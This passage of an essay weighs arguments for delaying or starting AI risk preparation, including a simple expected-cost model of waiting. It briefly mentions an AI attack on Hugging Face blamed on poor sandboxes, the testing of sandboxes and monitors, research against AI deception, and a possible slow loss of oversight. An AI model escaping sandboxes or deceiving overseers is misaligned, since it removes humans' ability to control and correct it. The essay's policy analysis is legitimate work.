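LeCun's reasons have shifted a little because he now has real incidents to explain. He blames the Hugging Face attack on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and calls such incidents totally preventable. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, and that AI improves too gradually for a superhuman system to take over suddenly. If better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, building them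 beforehand would have been useful. But LeCun also thinks AI needs a completely new kind of system to understand the physical world, so he can still doubt that safety work on today's models will carry over.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and the education company Coursera, gave the best-known argument that the danger is too distant to work on now in a February 2015 interview. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said pollution might be killing people there in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison in March 2016 and said he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to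 join one. He did expect robots to take people's jobs.

Ng still dismisses the danger, but his recent arguments are less about how far off it is. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. He also accused large companies of spreading fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and again accused the industry of using them for publicity and to shape regulation.

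Others object mainly to the effect on public debate. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI is already causing harm and that constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan has complained since at least 2019 about how people talk about AI. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he says that superintelligence is a fine topic for occasional science-fiction talk but "very, very harmful" as the dominant one.

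Politicians have limited time, and a parliament that spends a year on superintelligence may neglect fraud or the effects of chatbots on children. The conflict is smaller when the same measure helps with both current harms and superintelligence. Constantin points out that one recital of the EU's AI Act covers cyberattacks and disinformation as well as loss of human control. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company and was also a warning about more capable agents.

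### Early rules and later tools

Even someone who expects an intelligence explosion might prefer to wait for better information, because a rule written too early may measure the wrong thing, as a limit on pre-training loss alone would.

Bad rules can also be hard to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space has remained effectively unchanged for almost 60 years. They see this as a reason to set good rules early, but it is an equally good reason not to rush.

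Research also gets easier as tools improve. Yudkowsky (2017) argued against waiting in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, but he also estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. His point was that difficult things in AI soon become easy. If that is also true of safety research, much of what people struggle with today will take very little effort later.

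### Why the warning may be unclear

Waiting makes sense only if people will recognise when to stop. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care.

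Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that no event would serve as such an alarm for advanced AI, because people can always dispute what an advance means.

Experts can also misjudge how close they are to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. A commenter on the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, where the player always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before rolling the 1.

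Yudkowsky chose examples in which the technology arrived sooner than predicted, and he admits that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. AI progress has also become easier to track since 2017, because researchers can now watch time horizons and the share of automated research rise. But he was right that people would keep arguing about the warning signs. METR and Anthropic disagreed for months about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold that the company itself had written. Yudkowsky even expected doubters to point out, shortly before such systems arrived, that no AI was writing computer science papers. AI agents now write such papers, and people disagree about their quality.

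In 2017 he wanted people to start working on alignment, but by 2025 he was calling for an international ban on building superintelligence.

### Aliens, treaties and choices nobody can undo

Yudkowsky borrows another comparison from Stuart Russell, that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in 30 years, people would start thinking about it immediately instead of waiting until it was closer. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who proposes waiting should have a schedule showing what to do and when. Russell has remained concerned, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

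The comparison is a good answer to Ng's remark about Mars, since a distant danger may still need early preparation, but it doesn't address doubts about whether the spaceship exists. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raises this doubt, saying the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions because nobody has seen a spaceship.

Some preparations would be slow even with very good AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. Officials and chief executives typically hold their posts for years, so decisions made before an intelligence explosion may settle who is in charge during it. Those people may have no time to learn, so they will rely on what they already know.

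Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Both could gain from agreeing now to share, but once one of them had built superintelligence, it would no longer have a reason to agree.

### A small model of the decision

Suppose that acting now costs C. If people wait, there is a probability p that dangerous systems arrive, and a probability q that a response begun at the first clear warning then comes too late. In that case people suffer a loss L. The expected cost of waiting is p × q × L, so acting now is better when:

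C < p × q × L

For illustration, let C be $20 billion, p be 5% and L be $10 trillion.

| Chance that the response is too late (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion | $20 billion | Wait |
| 50% | $250 billion | $20 billion | Act now |

Two people who agree on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and what precautions cost could still disagree about whether risk management can wait, because they expect different amounts of time to react. With these numbers, the answer changes at q = 4%.

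L is hard to estimate, but people can still give it a value. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The value of q depends on how long a response takes and how much time is available. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the window for a response was roughly 7 to 19 months. Suppose every length in that range is equally likely, and a response completed after the window closes is too late. If the response takes 12 months, q is 5/12, or about 42%. If people first spend four months arguing about whether the warning is real, q rises to 75%. If they have prepared well enough to respond in eight months, it falls to about 8%.

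LeCun expects gradual progress, which would leave years to correct each problem and make q close to zero. Yudkowsky expects no agreed warning until very near the end, which would make q close to 1. There is some evidence that companies can react after a warning, since Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face attack. But a slow loss of oversight might not leave a lot of evidence, as that attack did.

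Ng disagrees mostly about p. If p is one in 10 million, waiting would cost at most $1 million in this example, even if every response came too late. But the $10 trillion figure is too low for extinction. A one in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, or $8 billion at $10 million per life. So even on Ng's odds, a cheap precaution that removed the risk could be worth its cost, though a long worldwide pause could not. The $8 billion counts only people alive today, and would be larger for anyone who also values future generations.

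The model assumes that early action removes the whole risk, and LeCun's jet engine analogy is most relevant to this assumption. If people can do little to make an unknown design safer, early work might prevent only a tenth of the loss. In the second row of the table, early work would then be worth $25 billion, barely more than it costs.

### Which problems can people leave to later AI?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the argument that people should work on alignment and leave all other preparations until later. On this view, other preparations won't matter if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems.

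MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until AI can help with them. By their test, a problem can usually wait if neither it nor the best chance to deal with it comes before such AI.

Drug discovery can wait if AI is about to make the search for new drugs much faster, because a large investment in searching by hand would help patients only for the short time before that happens. They also think nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough that preparing for it can wait, though they would like a few people to become experts in it now.

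Efforts to prevent a seizure of power can't wait for superintelligent systems, because a small group might take over a country using far less capable AI. The group would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power.

Rules for space can't wait either, even though nobody is about to settle other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, which could set precedents for a long time. They suggest, among other things, requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. The purpose of acting early would be to keep space unclaimed until later AI could help people decide how to govern it.

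They also want governments to make sure they can use helpful AI when it arrives. In March 2025, when they wrote this, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing procurement rules and training staff takes time, and a delay of a few months could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion.

The test is useful because people can apply it to each problem separately instead of arguing about waiting in general. But it depends on predicting the order in which AI will gain different abilities, which forecasters are not very good at. It also assumes that people can trust the later AI. Oversight of AI therefore can't wait, because people need it before they can safely leave other problems to AI.

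### Promises with a trigger

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or warning sign appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who cite Holden Karnofsky's work on the idea, point out that such a commitment needn't slow AI development until the condition is met. Before then, it mainly requires designing and running the tests, so someone who thinks the condition is 50 years away should have little objection to signing.

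Such a commitment can also partly serve as a fire alarm, because people agree beforehand on what will count as one. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that an intelligence explosion has begun when, for example, AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine-learning researchers. But a clear trigger is hard to choose. According to Anthropic, AI writes over 80% of the company's new code but leads only 26% of its research and development, so the trigger might have passed already or might still be some way off.

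People also need to practise responding. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them as children. So, the reader suggests, it might help to choose a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and train people to respond to it. The war games that Chan and colleagues recommend could provide this training.

In the decision model, a conditional commitment mainly reduces q. Suppose the commitment costs $1 billion and halves the chance that the response comes too late.

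| Original value of q | Wait | Make a conditional commitment | Act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| 50% | $250 billion | $126 billion | $20 billion |

These totals leave out the burden of the later response, which people would bear whether or not they had made the commitment. The commitment is the best choice when people would probably have enough time even without it. When they probably wouldn't, it is much better than simply waiting but far worse than acting now.

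A commitment also can't replace work that takes years. If a company promises to stop until it has good enough safeguards, and nobody has developed any, the company will either stop for a very long time or find a reason to break its promise.

### Preparing without believing in an explosion

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute. They used "normal" to reject the tendency, common to utopian and dystopian predictions, to treat AI as something like a separate species. A normal technology in their sense can still be important, since they also called electricity and the internet normal technologies.

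Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this position and announce a research organisation, STABL, to work on it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They plan regular tests for early signs of recursive self-improvement, using open-ended research instead of tasks with checkable answers. This is a change in emphasis from the 2025 essay, but they still hold its central claim about slow adoption.

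They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any change. For instance, they agree that clinical trials would limit how fast AI could cure diseases, but treat that as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster.

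Kapoor and colleagues want alignment to be only one of many defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on every model behaving well or on keeping models from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

Critical infrastructure is a good example. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. An electricity company that can still run its grid when its AI fails is better off whether the failure comes from a software bug, a criminal or a misaligned system.

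These ordinary benefits reduce the net cost of preparing. Suppose a resilience programme costs $20 billion but saves $18 billion by preventing everyday failures, for a net cost of $2 billion. If q is only 2%, waiting costs $10 billion, so the programme is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the catastrophic loss. If the everyday savings exceed $20 billion, the programme is worthwhile even if an explosion is impossible.

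Resilience is less helpful if the people who control the defences are the ones seizing power, or if a hostile system can find new weaknesses faster than people can fix them. Resilience may also take a long time to build. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations change slowly, hospitals and power companies will be slow to adopt both AI and defences. That is a reason not to delay their programme, even though the case for it doesn't depend on expecting an intelligence explosion.

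### What has changed now that AI does AI research

Of the arguments for waiting, the claim that such systems are far off has lost the most force. In 2015 Ng talked about AI turning evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. AI now does much of the work of AI research at some leading companies, and many forecasters disagree by years about when it will do nearly all of it. It is no longer reasonable to compare the question to overpopulation on Mars, though this doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

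Useful work on managing the risks also now seems possible. Researchers can test sandboxes and monitors on AI agents that do research, and Anthropic has found a method against deception that also worked on a larger model. LeCun may be right that the most dangerous systems will have a different design, in which case some of this work will be wasted. But secure computers, incident reports and outside inspectors should still be useful, much as pilot licences were after jets arrived.

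His faith in gradual refinement is harder to judge. Refinement has worked reasonably well so far, as when the UK AI Security Institute repaired its testing environment within a month or two of a serious incident. It will keep working only while repairs take less time than AI takes to become much more dangerous, and whether they do depends on q.

The worry about locking in the wrong rule has not weakened, because training methods are still changing and a badly chosen limit could push companies towards riskier methods. This is a better argument against detailed technical limits than against reporting requirements, which governments can revise as they learn. Ng's suspicion of rules that large companies help to write also remains reasonable, whatever the odds of extinction.

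As AI tools improve, there is more reason to postpone some work. Anthropic's safety research agents cost $22 an hour in April 2026, and in a year or two AI may cheaply do many studies that would occupy a team of people today. It makes sense to leave such studies until then if people can easily check the results and nothing urgent depends on them. It makes much less sense to postpone learning how to check the AI, or starting negotiations that will take years.
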